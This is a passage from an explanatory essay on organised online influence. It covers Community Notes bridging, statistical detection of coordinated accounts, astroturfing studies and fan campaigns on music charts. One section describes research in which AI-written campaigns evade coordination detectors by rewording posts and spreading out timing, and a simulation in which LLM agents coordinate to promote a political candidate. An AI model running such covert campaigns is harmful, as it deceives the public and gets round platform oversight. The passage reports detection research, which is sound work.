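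The method gives a lot of influence to the side with fewer raters. If five of the original ten opponents changed their minds, i_n would rise to 0.75, whereas 400 new supporters on the larger side had no effect. This makes it tempting to pose as an opponent. Selvam and colleagues show that this is possible, although X has added defences.

X's high standard also keeps many notes from appearing. In data up to January 2025, about 60 per cent of ratings were "helpful", but only 8 per cent of the 1.85 million notes had reached "helpful" status. Most of the rest were still waiting for more ratings. Baxter and colleagues argue that showing an accurate note achieves little if one side will dismiss it, and may reduce trust in the whole system.

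A music chart would be harder to run this way, because a jazz record that only jazz fans love hasn't failed, unlike a correction that persuades only people who already agree. The chart also has no record of dislike, since every play counts in a song's favour, whereas Community Notes collects unfavourable ratings. If the model used only plays, every song would look equally popular with everyone who had played it. The chart company would have to count not playing a song as a vote against it, although most people who haven't played it have probably never heard of it.

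### Which similarities make people a bloc?

None of these rules requires judging motives, but they differ in how they determine whose support overlaps. The difference matters for the 400 fans at the streaming party, who want to push a single song. The table shows roughly what would happen if a chart adopted each rule.

| Rule | Effect on the fans' song | How a group could avoid the rule |
|---|---|---|
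| Reddit's demotion, applied to artists | None, unless the artist already has other songs on the chart | Spread its support over several artists |
| E Pluribus Hugo | None, if the fans support nothing else | Choose one song |
| Pairwise discount | Small, if each fan contributes little | Recruit many people who each do a little |
| Gitcoin's group formula | Their support counts for nothing, if they support nothing else | Support a varied set of other songs |
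| Bridging | Their extra support counts for little, if they are all on one side | Recruit on both sides |

Reddit's rule and E Pluribus Hugo were each a response to a group taking over a whole page or category. They prevent a star's fans from filling the top ten with every track on a new album, but they don't help a musician who loses tenth place to one heavily promoted song. Capping the plays counted per listener would help that musician more. The group formula and bridging can reduce the fans' influence on a single song, but they require information about what else the fans like or what views they hold.

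The climate donors and the Gitcoin managers' complaint show the problem with ignoring motives. A rule based only on similar behaviour treats people who agree independently the same as people who planned together. Defenders can answer that correlated support is weaker evidence in either case. That is a good reason to discount it in a system that recommends music to strangers, but a poor one in an election or a chart of total sales, where nobody claims that one person's vote or purchase predicts another's.

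Someone also has to decide which similarities matter. Reddit chose forums, Gitcoin chose shared projects, and Community Notes uses whatever division best explains its ratings. The Ash Center recognises that such choices give platforms a lot of power and suggests letting the people affected decide what a ranking should reward.

The choice can leave a bloc untouched. For example, a post might criticise a famous singer, and 400 of her fans might arrange to rate a flattering note "helpful". If the main division among raters is political and her fans come equally from the left and the right, the model records 200 supporters on each side. This is the last row of the worked example, where i_n rises to 0.98. None of the fans has lied about their politics or used a second account, and they really do agree across the political divide. But the division that matters for this note is between the singer's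 fans and everyone else, and a model with one number for each rater's viewpoint can't measure both that division and the political one.

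## Can activity data reveal manipulation?

Suppose a platform's records show that 400 accounts played the same song within an hour. To conclude that this was manipulation, an investigator has to infer first that the accounts were acting together, and second that acting together amounted to manipulation. Either inference could be wrong, because 400 strangers might all play a song that a radio presenter has just mentioned, and fans can openly hold a streaming party. Most research on detection concerns the first inference, and activity data are much less help with the second.

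### How detectors find groups

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method that many later detectors follow. It links accounts that leave the same traces, such as identical images or sequences of hashtags. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, applied the method to about 4.5 million tweets, nearly all from the first ten weeks of the war in 2023. They worked in four steps:

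1. **List what each account shared.** They recorded the accounts it retweeted and the hashtags, links, words and images it used, leaving out rare items and accounts with little activity.
2. **Compare every pair of accounts.** Two accounts get a high similarity score if they share many of the same items, and unusual items count for more than common ones.
3. **Keep the strongest links.** They kept only the top 1 in 100,000 scores.
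4. **Extract the groups.** Accounts that the remaining links connect, directly or through other accounts, form a group. They ignored groups with fewer than six members.

This produced 11 groups with 541 accounts. Every link came from retweeting the same accounts or using the same words.

Many studies also require the shared actions to fall within a set time window, which ranges from seconds to weeks across studies (Panayiotou et al., 2026, *Setting the clock*). A short window suits tightly scripted activity, such as the Indian party volunteers pasting tweets at a set time. A long window can also pick up loosely organised movements, but it will include more unconnected people.

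The method can also produce groups when nobody is coordinating. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, so a rule that keeps the most similar 1 in 100,000 will keep about 500 pairs whatever the accounts were doing. An investigator therefore needs to know how much similarity to expect by chance.

### What counts as chance?

In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) test each pair of accounts against a null model, a statistical description of how accounts would behave if they were not coordinating. For each item that both accounts acted on, such as a link that both posted, they measure the average gap between one account's action and the other's next action. They then redraw the timestamps 100 times according to the null model and count how often the average gap is at least as short as the real one. If this happens 4 times, the pair's p-value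 for that item is (4 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.05. They combine the p-values for all the items the pair shared.

They compare four null models. To see how the models differ, suppose two people each play a new single at 8 p.m. on its release day.

- The **uniform-modality** model spreads actions evenly over the whole period in which anyone performed that type of action. It treats the coincidence as surprising, although both people may simply have been waiting for the single.
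- The **uniform-account** model does the same over the period in which each account was active, so it also ignores daily routines and release dates.
- The **account-activity** model keeps the date of each action and redraws the hour from the account's usual hours on that day of the week. It allows for people who always listen in the evening, but not for a rush to hear a new song.
- The **item-virality** model redraws the times from those at which all accounts acted on the item. It allows for the rush but not for people's routines.

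None of the four accounts for both routine activity and sudden rushes. The item-virality model would also have trouble with a streaming party for an obscure song. If the 400 fans provide most of the song's plays, the model treats the party's listening pattern as normal.

### How strong does the signal have to be?

Iannucci and colleagues convert each pair's p-value into a score:

score = −ln(p) − 1

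A p-value of 0.05 gives a score of about 2. Pairs that act independently have an average score of 0 if the null model is right. The signal strength, μ, is the average score of pairs in which both accounts belong to the coordinating group.

If *k* of *n* accounts are coordinating, the table of scores for every pair contains a *k*-by-*k* block of raised values. Statisticians have studied how strong such a block must be before anyone can detect it. Iannucci and colleagues adapt those results and derive two boundaries. No test is reliable if the signal is below

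μ_IT = min{ √(2 ln(n/k)/(k − 1)), √2 n/k² }

and a fast test works if it is above

μ_comp = min{ √n/(k − 1), √(2n(n − 1))/(k(k − 1)) }.

With 10,000 accounts and a group of 100, the lower boundary is √(2 × 4.605/99), or about 0.31, and the upper one is 100/99, or about 1.01. Below 0.31, no test is reliable, in the sense that the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of missing the group is always at least 0.34, compared with 1 for guessing.

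A signal of 1.01 is weak for any one pair of accounts, with a typical p-value of about 0.13. It is detectable because 100 accounts form 4,950 pairs, and the evidence from them adds up.

Between the boundaries, detection is "hard". Above about 0.43, an investigator could in principle find the group by checking every possible set of 100 accounts, but there are more than 10²⁴¹ such sets. Nobody has proved whether any test would work between 0.31 and 0.43.

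The size of the group matters a great deal:

| Coordinating accounts among 10,000 | No reliable test below | A fast test works above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.81 | 5.26 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| 400 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A fan club of 400 is therefore much easier to detect than a covert team of 20, although the team may be the one that deserves attention. Detecting a group is also easier than identifying its members. The fast test that works just above 0.09 for the group of 400 adds up all the scores, which shows that some accounts are coordinating but not which ones.

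Combining several types of action can help. If a group coordinates equally strongly in *M* types of action and every pair can be tested in all of them, each boundary falls by a factor of √M. With seven types, the upper boundary for 100 accounts would fall from 1.01 to 0.38.

### The method on 26 known operations

Iannucci and colleagues tried this on 26 influence operations that Twitter had identified, along with ordinary accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same dates. They looked at seven types of action: hashtags, links, mentions, and two kinds each of replies and reposts, matched either by the post or by its author. They also combined all seven types for each operation. This gave 199 usable cases, most covering one type of action in one operation. They measured the signal in each case and used the boundaries to predict how difficult detection would be.

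| Null model | Easy | Hard | Impossible | No measurable signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 168 (84%) | 25 | 6 | 0 |
| Uniform-account | 162 (81%) | 26 | 10 | 1 |
| Account-activity | 107 (54%) | 24 | 51 | 17 |
| Item-virality | 72 (36%) | 13 | 14 | 100 |

Every row uses the same accounts and actions; only the definition of chance changes. Neither extreme is very reliable. Under the uniform models, ordinary accounts usually score above zero, so some of the apparent signal comes from people reacting to the same events. The item-virality model can understate the signal, because many posts and links in the data had only two accounts acting on them. If each of those accounts acted once, their timing counts as entirely expected under the model.

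The predictions were still useful. Iannucci and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 if a method finds exactly the right accounts and 0 if it finds none of them. Their best method had a median score of 0.39 to 0.48 in the easy cases, depending on the null model, and no more than 0.04 in the hard and impossible ones.

Even in the easy cases, the method typically found only about a third of an operation's accounts. The researchers also gave it the number of accounts to look for, which a platform wouldn't know. Its median score across all single-type cases under the uniform-account model was 0.40, still slightly above the 0.39 scored by the best of the 20 methods in an earlier benchmark, *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025).

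The most important result for investigators is that a dense group, whose members have unusually high scores with one another, is weak evidence that they have found an operation. One of the methods searches for the densest group by removing accounts one at a time. Under the uniform-account model, the resulting group was significantly denser than chance in 192 of the 199 cases, but only 143 of the groups contained more of the operation's accounts than a random selection would.

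Combining the seven types of action made this worse. Most operations then counted as easy to detect, but typically only 4 to 22 per cent of the accounts the method returned belonged to the operation. The groups it found had stronger signals than the operations themselves. The data don't show why, but some of these supposedly ordinary accounts may have belonged to fan clubs or campaigns, or their owners may just have had similar habits.

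The uniform models recovered the operations best, even though they describe ordinary behaviour worst. Iannucci and colleagues think this may reflect how the test data were collected. Twitter may have caught the least concealed operations, and the sample of ordinary accounts included at most 100 posts from each. A method that does well on these 26 operations could therefore do much worse against a more careful operation.

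### Comparisons with ordinary users

Other researchers compare suspicious accounts directly with ordinary ones, without starting from a theory. In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) studied 33 astroturfing campaigns, most of which Twitter had exposed. They linked two accounts if both posted the same message within a minute, or if on at least ten occasions both retweeted the same message within a minute of each other. On average, this method caught 74 per cent of a campaign's accounts. For the Russian campaign aimed at the United States, it caught more than 80 per cent and wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of comparison users.

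They attribute this to how astroturfing is organised. The people who run the accounts are often doing a job, so they tend to post during office hours, and many take shortcuts, such as pasting the same message into several accounts.

Schoch and colleagues then looked at #allesindenArm, a grassroots campaign in which Germans encouraged one another to get vaccinated against Covid-19. Its participants coordinated openly to some extent, but their activity resembled that of randomly chosen users. This suggests that timing and repeated text can distinguish some grassroots campaigns from astroturfing. However, this was a single campaign, and its participants wrote personal messages. The same test would probably flag India's party volunteers, who follow a script, even if they believed what they posted.

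The 74 per cent figure may also be too high, because Twitter could have used similar techniques to find the campaigns. A South Korean campaign provides a partial check, since investigators took the account names from secret service agents' laptops. However, *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* reports that Chinese and Iranian operations exposed in 2019 showed little or no coordinated link-sharing within short periods.

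The results depend heavily on who is in the comparison group. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) used comparison groups that included members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament, and found that the political groups showed some of the same patterns as influence operations. It warns that a yes-or-no classifier may therefore overestimate how many accounts belong to disinformation campaigns. Schoch and colleagues object that politicians are a poor stand-in for ordinary citizens because staff often run their accounts. That is fair, but platforms will also run their detectors on politicians' accounts, which shouldn't be flagged as a foreign operation.

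Fan activity can also be hard to tell from manipulation. *Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections* (2025) searched election-season Twitter data for coordinated retweeting. The cluster with the most suspected coordinators consisted largely of people promoting K-pop bands for music awards. The suspected accounts appeared to be doing much the same thing as everyone else in the cluster.

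A comparison group can also overturn a claim. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* reported strategic interaction among thirteen states. In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) re-examined this claim by adding a comparison group of ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. They measured how much each account retweeted and replied to another state's posts, adjusting for the account's activity and the number of posts available. They also checked whether accounts from different states shared the same links, hashtags, retweets or wording.

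None of the 197 tests found significantly more coordination between states than among the ordinary users. The accounts linked to Qatar and those linked to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had looked connected in the overall totals. But the p-values for that pair were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies, so ordinary behaviour could easily explain the connection. These results don't rule out coordination between the states. The Qatari operation, for example, had only 29 accounts, which makes a modest effect hard to detect.

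### Does coordination indicate manipulation?

Even when a detector correctly finds a coordinated group, the group's activity may not show whether it is manipulative. One of the 11 groups that Elmas and colleagues examined was a campaign by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organisation that openly asked supporters to press the US Congress for a ceasefire. The accounts in this group had all posted the same sentence with a link to the campaign. Elmas and colleagues suspected that some were retweet bots but could not confirm it. If the organisation had given supporters a ready-made message to post, the activity would have looked much the same.

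Other groups shared peace messages from the Ahmadiyya Muslim community or asked for satellite internet access for Gaza. Elmas and colleagues looked for misleading claims in the 191 posts that at least five members of a group had retweeted. They found 12, all in three of the groups. A fourth group copied and pasted a misleading claim about a hospital explosion, but its posts had too few retweets to be among the 191. The count of 12 may be too low, because an AI model screened the posts and a researcher checked only those it had flagged.

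Hostile language did not indicate which groups were misleading people. The group with the largest increase in toxic language spread none of the 12 misleading posts, while one of the least toxic groups spread five. In a simulation, removing up to 30 of the most active retweeters did not completely stop the groups from spreading any of the 12 posts. Removing the nine accounts that had spread the largest number of misleading posts stopped five of them, but a platform could do this only if it already knew which posts were misleading. Elmas and colleagues conclude that detecting coordination is not a sufficient basis for moderation.

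False positives become a bigger problem when manipulation is rare. Suppose a platform has 1,000 organised groups, of which 50 are influence operations and 950 are legitimate groups such as fan clubs, charities and unions. A detector catches 90 per cent of the operations and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the legitimate groups.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operations | 45 | 5 | 50 |
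| Other organised groups | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged groups, or 32 per cent, are operations. For 90 per cent of the flagged groups to be operations, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5 per cent.

The 1 per cent rate that Schoch and colleagues measured doesn't show that this is achievable, because it describes individual users who mostly weren't organised. There is little evidence about the relevant rate, which is the one for organised groups that are not operations. A detector that responded only to coordination would presumably flag most such groups.

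A platform can still use such a detector to decide which groups to investigate. Its staff could then check for shared devices or invented identities. But that evidence doesn't come from the pattern of activity, and it won't settle a dispute about real fans using their own accounts.

### AI-run accounts that vary their behaviour

A language model can write a different message for every account, which removes some of the shortcuts that gave earlier campaigns away. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how this affects detectors by adding AI-written campaigns to real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels, which are feeds that broadcast to subscribers. The real messages came from mid-2025, around the war between Iran and Israel. Each campaign had 5 to 20 fake channels, which published ten ordinary-looking posts a day along with one or four that promoted an invented story.

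The table shows the chance that a detector gave a randomly chosen campaign channel a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| What the detector looked for | Campaign that made no attempt to hide it | Campaign that changed its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 100%, when channels copied one another | 36–53%, when each channel reworded the message |
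| Matching times | 95–97%, when channels posted within five minutes | 42–54%, when they spread posts over six hours |
| Similar meaning | 100%, with four campaign posts a day | 87–94%, with one vaguely worded post a day |

Detectors that looked for shared links likewise worked only if the campaign shared links. Detectors that compared the meaning of posts were much more robust, and worked even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

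The detector would be of little practical use against quiet campaigns, despite the high figures of 87 to 94 per cent. Of the ten channels it rated most suspicious, on average no more than one belonged to the campaign. The others were real channels that happened to resemble one another closely, such as those relaying the same news agencies.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also lowered the detector's threshold until it caught 80 per cent of the channels in the campaign that was hardest to detect. It then wrongly flagged about 17 per cent of the real channels. The false-positive rate was 30 per cent for channels offering alternative views of geopolitics and 27 per cent for those aligned with Iran, but only 2 per cent for Palestinian and other Arab channels and zero for Israeli ones. The exact rates are uncertain because some categories were small, with only eight Israeli channels. Still, a platform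 that tried to catch quiet campaigns this way could penalise some political communities much more than others.

AI accounts may also need less organising. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) describes a simulated social network in which ten AI agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag to 40 others. In one version the ten knew only their goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they regularly discussed tactics and voted on them. Agents that merely knew their teammates coordinated almost as strongly as those that held votes.

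This could make it harder to find proof of an agreement. Unlike people who swap likes, these agents didn't need to agree on any rules, so the only record of the arrangement might be the operator's instructions. But the agents weren't trying to hide, and as they became better organised they increasingly reposted the same things and wrote similar messages, which are patterns that existing detectors look for.

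Detecting campaigns by meaning may also get harder as more ordinary people write with the same few AI models. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated version of their Telegram network in which AI agents played the real channels, and every detector failed. The simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so the campaign did not stand out. Real users are unlikely to become that similar.

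The simulation also showed that a successful campaign can be hard to distinguish from the people it persuades. Some ordinary channels that followed the campaign's channels began repeating its claims in their own posts, although they had no part in organising it. In each of the two runs with reworded messages, the detector wrongly flagged about 65 ordinary channels, including 11 that had picked up the campaign's story in this way. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest that telling such channels from the campaign's own would require other evidence, such as an account's history and who influenced whom.

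## Do organised fans distort music charts?

Fan clubs often publish their instructions, so a chart company may not need a detector to spot a campaign. It still has to decide whether the campaign has distorted the chart, which depends on what the chart is for.

### Listeners, listening, spending or devotion

In a hypothetical week, 400 fans each play a song 30 times and buy two copies of it, while 10,000 unconnected people each play another song once and nobody buys that song.

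| What the chart measures | Fans' song | Other song | What would make the fans' figure wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 400 people | 10,000 people | Fans using extra accounts |
| Listening | 12,000 plays | 10,000 plays | Fans leaving the song on with nobody listening |
| Spending | 800 copies | None | Money from the record label, or from outside the country the chart covers |
| Devotion | 30 plays per person | 1 play per person | Fans playing the song only because an organiser asked them to |

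The fans' song leads on every measure except the number of listeners. The fans' planning doesn't by itself make any of these figures wrong, but a chart of plays or sales will still mislead anyone who reads it as a count of people.

Play counts can be a poor guide to how many people are listening. In *Unveiling the Listener Structure Underlying K-pop's Global Success*, Nakamura, Nishimoto and colleagues (2025) analysed about a billion plays logged by 55,000 users of the music service Last.fm from 2005 to 2019. The most active 10 per cent of listeners accounted for about 90 per cent of the plays of Korean pop (K-pop). If 1,000 listeners produced 10,000 plays in that proportion, 100 of them would average 90 plays each and the other 900 about one each. K-pop plays were more concentrated than those of established genres with similar totals, and than those of four other fast-growing genres. The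 pattern held in most of the countries studied but not in Indonesia, where the sample was very small.

Nakamura and colleagues think organised streaming is part of the reason. Their data can't confirm this, since people who love a band may play it every day without being told to. Last.fm's users are also an unrepresentative sample, because about 70 per cent are men, whereas K-pop fans are mostly young women.

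### How fans organise

The most detailed account of fan campaigns comes from China. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 43 organisers from 12 fan clubs between 2021 and 2023 for *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*. Two of the researchers spent an hour or two each weekday doing the same liking, reposting and commenting as ordinary members.

Organisers write tutorials that tell members what to do on each platform. They usually start by collecting other clubs' tutorials, then test the advice and revise it. One organiser believed YouTube counts no more than three to five plays of a video per person per day. Chinese fans often exceeded that, so the organiser's club advised them to log out before watching. Clubs abroad told their members to stay logged in, because most watched less and wanted every play to count. Neither group knew how YouTube's system worked.

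Sometimes organisers have better information. An employee of the company that owns Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, told one organiser to concentrate likes and comments on the post at the top of a topic. Her club tried it, and the topic trended for about two hours. She took this as proof that the advice was right, though a single success is weak evidence.

The organisers estimated that about 10 per cent of a club's followers take part in simple daily tasks, 3 to 5 per cent in complicated ones, and up to 20 per cent around an album release or a major award. For a club with 500,000 followers, that would be about 50,000 people on an ordinary day and up to 100,000 for a new album. Even if these guesses are ten times too high, 5,000 people on an ordinary day would be a large campaign.

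Fans do this work because they think it helps the artist's career. Organisers told Xiao and colleagues that brands look at sales, rankings and engagement when they choose celebrities for advertisements. A brand that wants to know whether fans will buy a phone can learn a lot from organised album sales, since they show how much fans are willing to spend. It would learn much less about what the general public thinks from organised likes.

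The study is stronger evidence of fan campaigns' methods than of their effectiveness. Two of the researchers had taken part in such campaigns for more than five years, and the clubs sometimes adopted the research team's suggestions.

### Kris Wu and the American iTunes store

In November 2018, Kris Wu, a Chinese-Canadian singer, released an album called *Antares*. Its songs took six of the top seven places on the US iTunes chart, according to the South China Morning Post, and kept Ariana Grande's new single from number one. Sixth Tone reported that many of Grande's fans had never heard of Wu and accused him of using bots. But Wu had 45 million followers on Weibo and only 158,000 on Twitter, which China blocks, so their not having heard of him was weak evidence that he had used bots.

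Another plausible explanation is that fans in China bought the album from the American store because it was not yet on sale at home. It came out in China on the Tuesday, and by Wednesday one of its tracks was at No. 116 on iTunes, according to Stereogum's *Kris Wu’s iTunes-Topping Sales Are Under Review*. Mateer (2018) adds that Wu's weak performance on streaming charts had also raised suspicion. Both facts fit either explanation. Sales would collapse whether someone switched off the bots or fans switched to their local store, and fans in China would not have shown up much on American streaming charts.

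Universal Music China called the performance of Wu's album *Antares* "genuine and effective". The magazine *That's* reported that Nielsen, which supplied Billboard's chart data, reviewed the sales and said it had not received the validation it required for some of them. *Antares* entered the main US album chart at No. 100, and Wu missed the Hot 100, the main songs chart. A failure to validate sales does not show who the buyers were, so it remains unclear whether the sales Nielsen left out came from bots, fans in China or both.

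The distinction between organised enthusiasm and manipulation matters less for an American chart than the argument about bots suggests. If the chart is meant to show what people in the United States are buying, purchases by fans in Shanghai make it inaccurate, even if each fan bought one copy and loved it.

### BTS and the Hot 100

The facts were much less in doubt in the dispute over BTS, a South Korean group. In the summer of 2021, its singles "Butter" and "Permission to Dance" together held the top of the Hot 100 for ten straight weeks. The chart combines streaming, radio airplay and sales. Hits usually get most of their points from streaming, but "Butter" relied mainly on sales, according to *Inside the Business of BTS*, Billboard's cover story that August.

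Fans around the world pooled money through PayPal to buy copies that would count as US sales. One organiser announced that she had enough for 448 sets of purchases, each apparently made up of 16 copies of "Permission to Dance" and 24 of "Butter", or 17,920 copies in all. "Permission to Dance" had reached No. 1 with 140,100 sales in its first week, so a few such funds could affect a song's chart position, though Billboard would not necessarily have counted every copy.

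Billboard limited how many copies of each version of a song could count per person per week. "Butter" had six digital versions and two physical ones, so even a limit of one copy per version would have let a fan add eight sales a week. iTunes checked whether a customer had already bought the song, but the group's own webstore, which made most of the sales, did not.

"Permission to Dance" entered the chart dated 24 July at No. 1, and "Butter" fell to No. 7. A week later they swapped places. Fans of Olivia Rodrigo, whose song "good 4 u" had been at No. 2, took this as a sign that BTS fans were deliberately switching their purchases from one song to the other. They were probably right, because demand from casual listeners seldom reverses so neatly, and BTS fans openly posted calls on Twitter to buy particular singles on the days when sales would help most.

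RM, a member of the group, called the complaint "a fair question" but said that Billboard should change its rules if it wanted No. 1 to mean something else. The head of the group's label denied organising the fans. Billboard does not count sales that an artist, label or manager has paid for.

RM's answer deals with the charge of cheating, at least for purchases within the rules, but it does not show that the chart measured popularity well. The journalist Chris Molanphy told the South China Morning Post that a fan who buys "Butter" six times in six weeks does not become six fans. Even as a measure of American spending, the chart was somewhat inaccurate because some of the money came from abroad.

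### "Earrings" and the bots

In early July 2026, Spotify removed more than 500,000 plays of "Earrings" by the American singer Malcolm Todd. The song fell from first to fourth on Spotify's daily US chart, according to Gil (2026) in *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets*. Paste Magazine's *Malcolm Fraud* (2026) says it was the global chart. CBS News' *Spotify removes streams of No. 1 song after suspicious Kalshi bets* (2026) reports that the song's plays had risen 70 per cent overnight and that Spotify did not believe the removed plays came from genuine listeners.

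Kalshi, a prediction market, let people bet on which songs would top Spotify's US chart in June. The Next Web (2026) reports that a week before the jump, traders had given "Earrings" about a 2.5 per cent chance of finishing the month at No. 1. Anyone who had bet on it early could make a large profit, and Kalshi paid out before Spotify corrected the chart. That gave bettors a motive to fake plays, but Spotify did not confirm a connection with betting, and Gil found no definitive evidence against Kalshi's traders. According to The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026), the fake plays appear to have had nothing to do with Todd or his label.

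Caleb Davies, who bets on charts, noticed the jump first. He called it an "11.24 sigma event" with a chance of about 1 in 77 octillion (77 followed by 27 zeros). That is the chance of a rise at least 11.24 standard deviations above average if daily changes follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Large jumps in plays are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution, because a song may appear in a film or go viral. A fan club's streaming party could look almost as improbable by this calculation.

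Davies was right to be suspicious, but his calculation showed only that something unusual had happened. The newsletter Garbage Day pointed out that Todd had no fan base or promotion that could explain such a leap. This is useful evidence, but Grande's fans had reasoned in much the same way about Wu, unaware that he had 45 million followers. Spotify could examine the plays themselves, so its conclusion carries more weight than either argument.

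The bots are easier to judge than the fans because they would distort any of the four kinds of chart. No people were behind the plays, so the plays reflected neither listening nor devotion. A fan who plays a song all night with the sound off falls in between, because she is devoted but isn't listening. K-pop fans did this so often that Melon, South Korea's leading music streaming service, changed its ranking in 2023 to exclude muted plays, as Xiao and colleagues report. The rule did not require Melon to judge anyone's motives, though fans could presumably get round it by turning the volume very low.

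### Limits on each person

Other chart rules, such as limits on how much each person can contribute, also avoid testing sincerity. Suppose a chart counts at most 10 plays of a song per person per day. The effect on the 400 fans depends on how they spread their 30 plays over the week.

| How each fan plays the song | Counted plays per fan | Total for 400 fans |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times in one day | 10 | 4,000 |
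| 15 times a day for two days | 20 | 8,000 |
| 10 times a day for three days | 30 | 12,000 |
| 4 or 5 times a day all week | 30 | 12,000 |

The other song still has 10,000 plays, so the limit changes the result only if the fans cram their plays into one or two days. A club that writes tutorials would tell them to spread their plays out, and might also tell them to play the song 10 times every day, which would give it 28,000 counted plays.

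A limit of 10 plays per person a week would hold the fans to 4,000 however they arranged them. But it would also discount four of the 14 weekly plays of anyone who listens to a new favourite twice a day. Any limit also depends on recognising the same person each time, which is harder when fans log out or open extra accounts.

Limits on purchases have a similar weakness if they apply to each version of a song separately. A limit on the song as a whole would have stopped BTS fans from gaining by buying all eight versions of "Butter". It would also have stopped Billboard from counting all of a collector's purchases, even though the collector spent real money on them.

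Bundles raise a different problem because someone who buys a T-shirt with an album included may want only the T-shirt. In 2020 Billboard stopped counting albums that came automatically with merchandise or concert tickets, though an album could still count if the buyer chose to add it for an extra charge. This rule treats the choice to pay extra as evidence that the buyer wanted the music, but it can't show whether a fan who buys four copies wants all four.

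### Paid plays, free plays and the 2027 rules

Billboard also gives different weights to paid and free plays. For its main album chart, the Billboard 200, it converts plays into album units so it can add them to sales. Until the end of 2025, one unit took 1,250 plays by paying subscribers or 3,750 plays on free services with advertising, according to Music Business Worldwide. For 2026, Billboard lowered these numbers to 1,000 and 2,500. YouTube thought this still undervalued free listening and withdrew its data from the charts.

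From January 2027, a unit will take only 1,500 free plays, and it will still take 1,000 paid plays. Houghton (2026) says in *Free Streams Count More on Billboard Charts, YouTube Returns* that the new formula will first cover the week of 1–7 January, for the charts dated 16 January. YouTube's data will return at the same time.

If the fans' song is on an album, their 12,000 plays contribute the following:

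| Billboard's formula | If all the plays are paid | If all the plays are free |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9.6 units | 3.2 units |
| 2026 | 12 units | 4.8 units |
| From January 2027 | 12 units | 8 units |

Free plays will therefore count for two-thirds more than they did in 2026. This will help artists whose listeners can't afford subscriptions, but also campaigns run on free accounts. Houghton notes that Billboard still weights plays by revenue, so the chart will continue to partly measure spending.

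The change will do little about bulk buying. One album sale counts as one unit, so if the 400 fans each bought the album once, they would add 400 units. They would need 400,000 paid plays, or 1,000 each, to add as many units by streaming. The new figure for free plays also applies to albums, and it is less clear how Billboard will treat free plays on the Hot 100, where BTS had its success.

### Removing the ranking

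Chinese platforms and regulators went further by changing which rankings existed. In December 2020, Weibo created a separate trending list for entertainment because fan campaigns kept pushing celebrity topics above the news. Xiao and colleagues describe this as a response to repeated manipulation. The new list protected readers looking for news but left fan clubs free to compete with one another on it.

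In August 2021 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, ordered platforms to abolish rankings of individual celebrities and groups. Platforms could still rank songs and films, but they had to give less weight to likes and comments. The regulator was trying to curb fan culture more broadly, including the pressure on young fans to spend money. It was therefore trying to protect fans as well as people whom a ranking might mislead.

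After the order removed one target, the clubs in the Chinese study continued to run campaigns on Weibo, music charts and foreign platforms during the following two years. The study did not compare activity before and after the order, so it can't show whether campaigns became smaller.

### What happens after a campaign?

A campaign that holds a chart position for only a few days probably does less harm than one that keeps other songs down for months. The known cases differ. Wu's sales collapsed within days. "Butter" was at No. 8 on the Hot 100 in late August 2021, according to E! News, but Cerezo (2021) reported in *BTS' 'Butter' rockets back to top of Billboard Hot 100* that it was back at No. 1 by early September.

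The Observer's *‘Butter’* (2021), an opinion piece in an American student newspaper, argues that this was new because earlier fan campaigns had given a "No. 1" to songs that were already hits, while songs without wider support soon disappeared. The argument is plausible, but it relies on a few remembered examples.

How quickly a song falls down the chart is an unreliable guide to its popularity. Fans can keep an unpopular song on the chart by continuing to buy it, and Wu's songs may have fallen quickly because his fans no longer needed the American store.

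Radio offers better evidence that a song has spread beyond its fans, since stations choose music for a general audience. "Butter" and an earlier BTS single, "Dynamite", were the first songs by an all-Korean group to reach the top ten of Billboard's Mainstream Top 40 Airplay chart. So "Butter" had some wider appeal, despite one Rodrigo fan's claim that BTS had no support from the general public. But stations might have played it without the campaign, or they might have played it because the campaign had made it No. 1.

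The Last.fm data show a similar mixture for K-pop as a whole. The share of users who played any K-pop barely changed between 2013 and 2016, then rose noticeably around 2017 as BTS and the girl group Blackpink became popular. But even in 2019, heavy listeners accounted for most of the plays. BTS's following has lasted. The group's comeback album went straight to the top of the Billboard 200 in March 2026, after a break of nearly four years. Michigan Public's *BTS rampages back to the top of the charts* (2026) treats the result as a foregone conclusion. The result is strong evidence that the group's fans are loyal, but it gives little indication of how many other people listen.

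To measure a campaign's effect, a researcher would need to know how many people outside the fan clubs played the song before, during and after the campaign, and how those numbers compare with the figures for similar songs that had no campaign. Streaming services could probably produce most of this data from their records, but public charts give only totals. The playlist experiment with simulated fans showed that a small group can get a song recommended to other people, but it did not show whether those people would like it.

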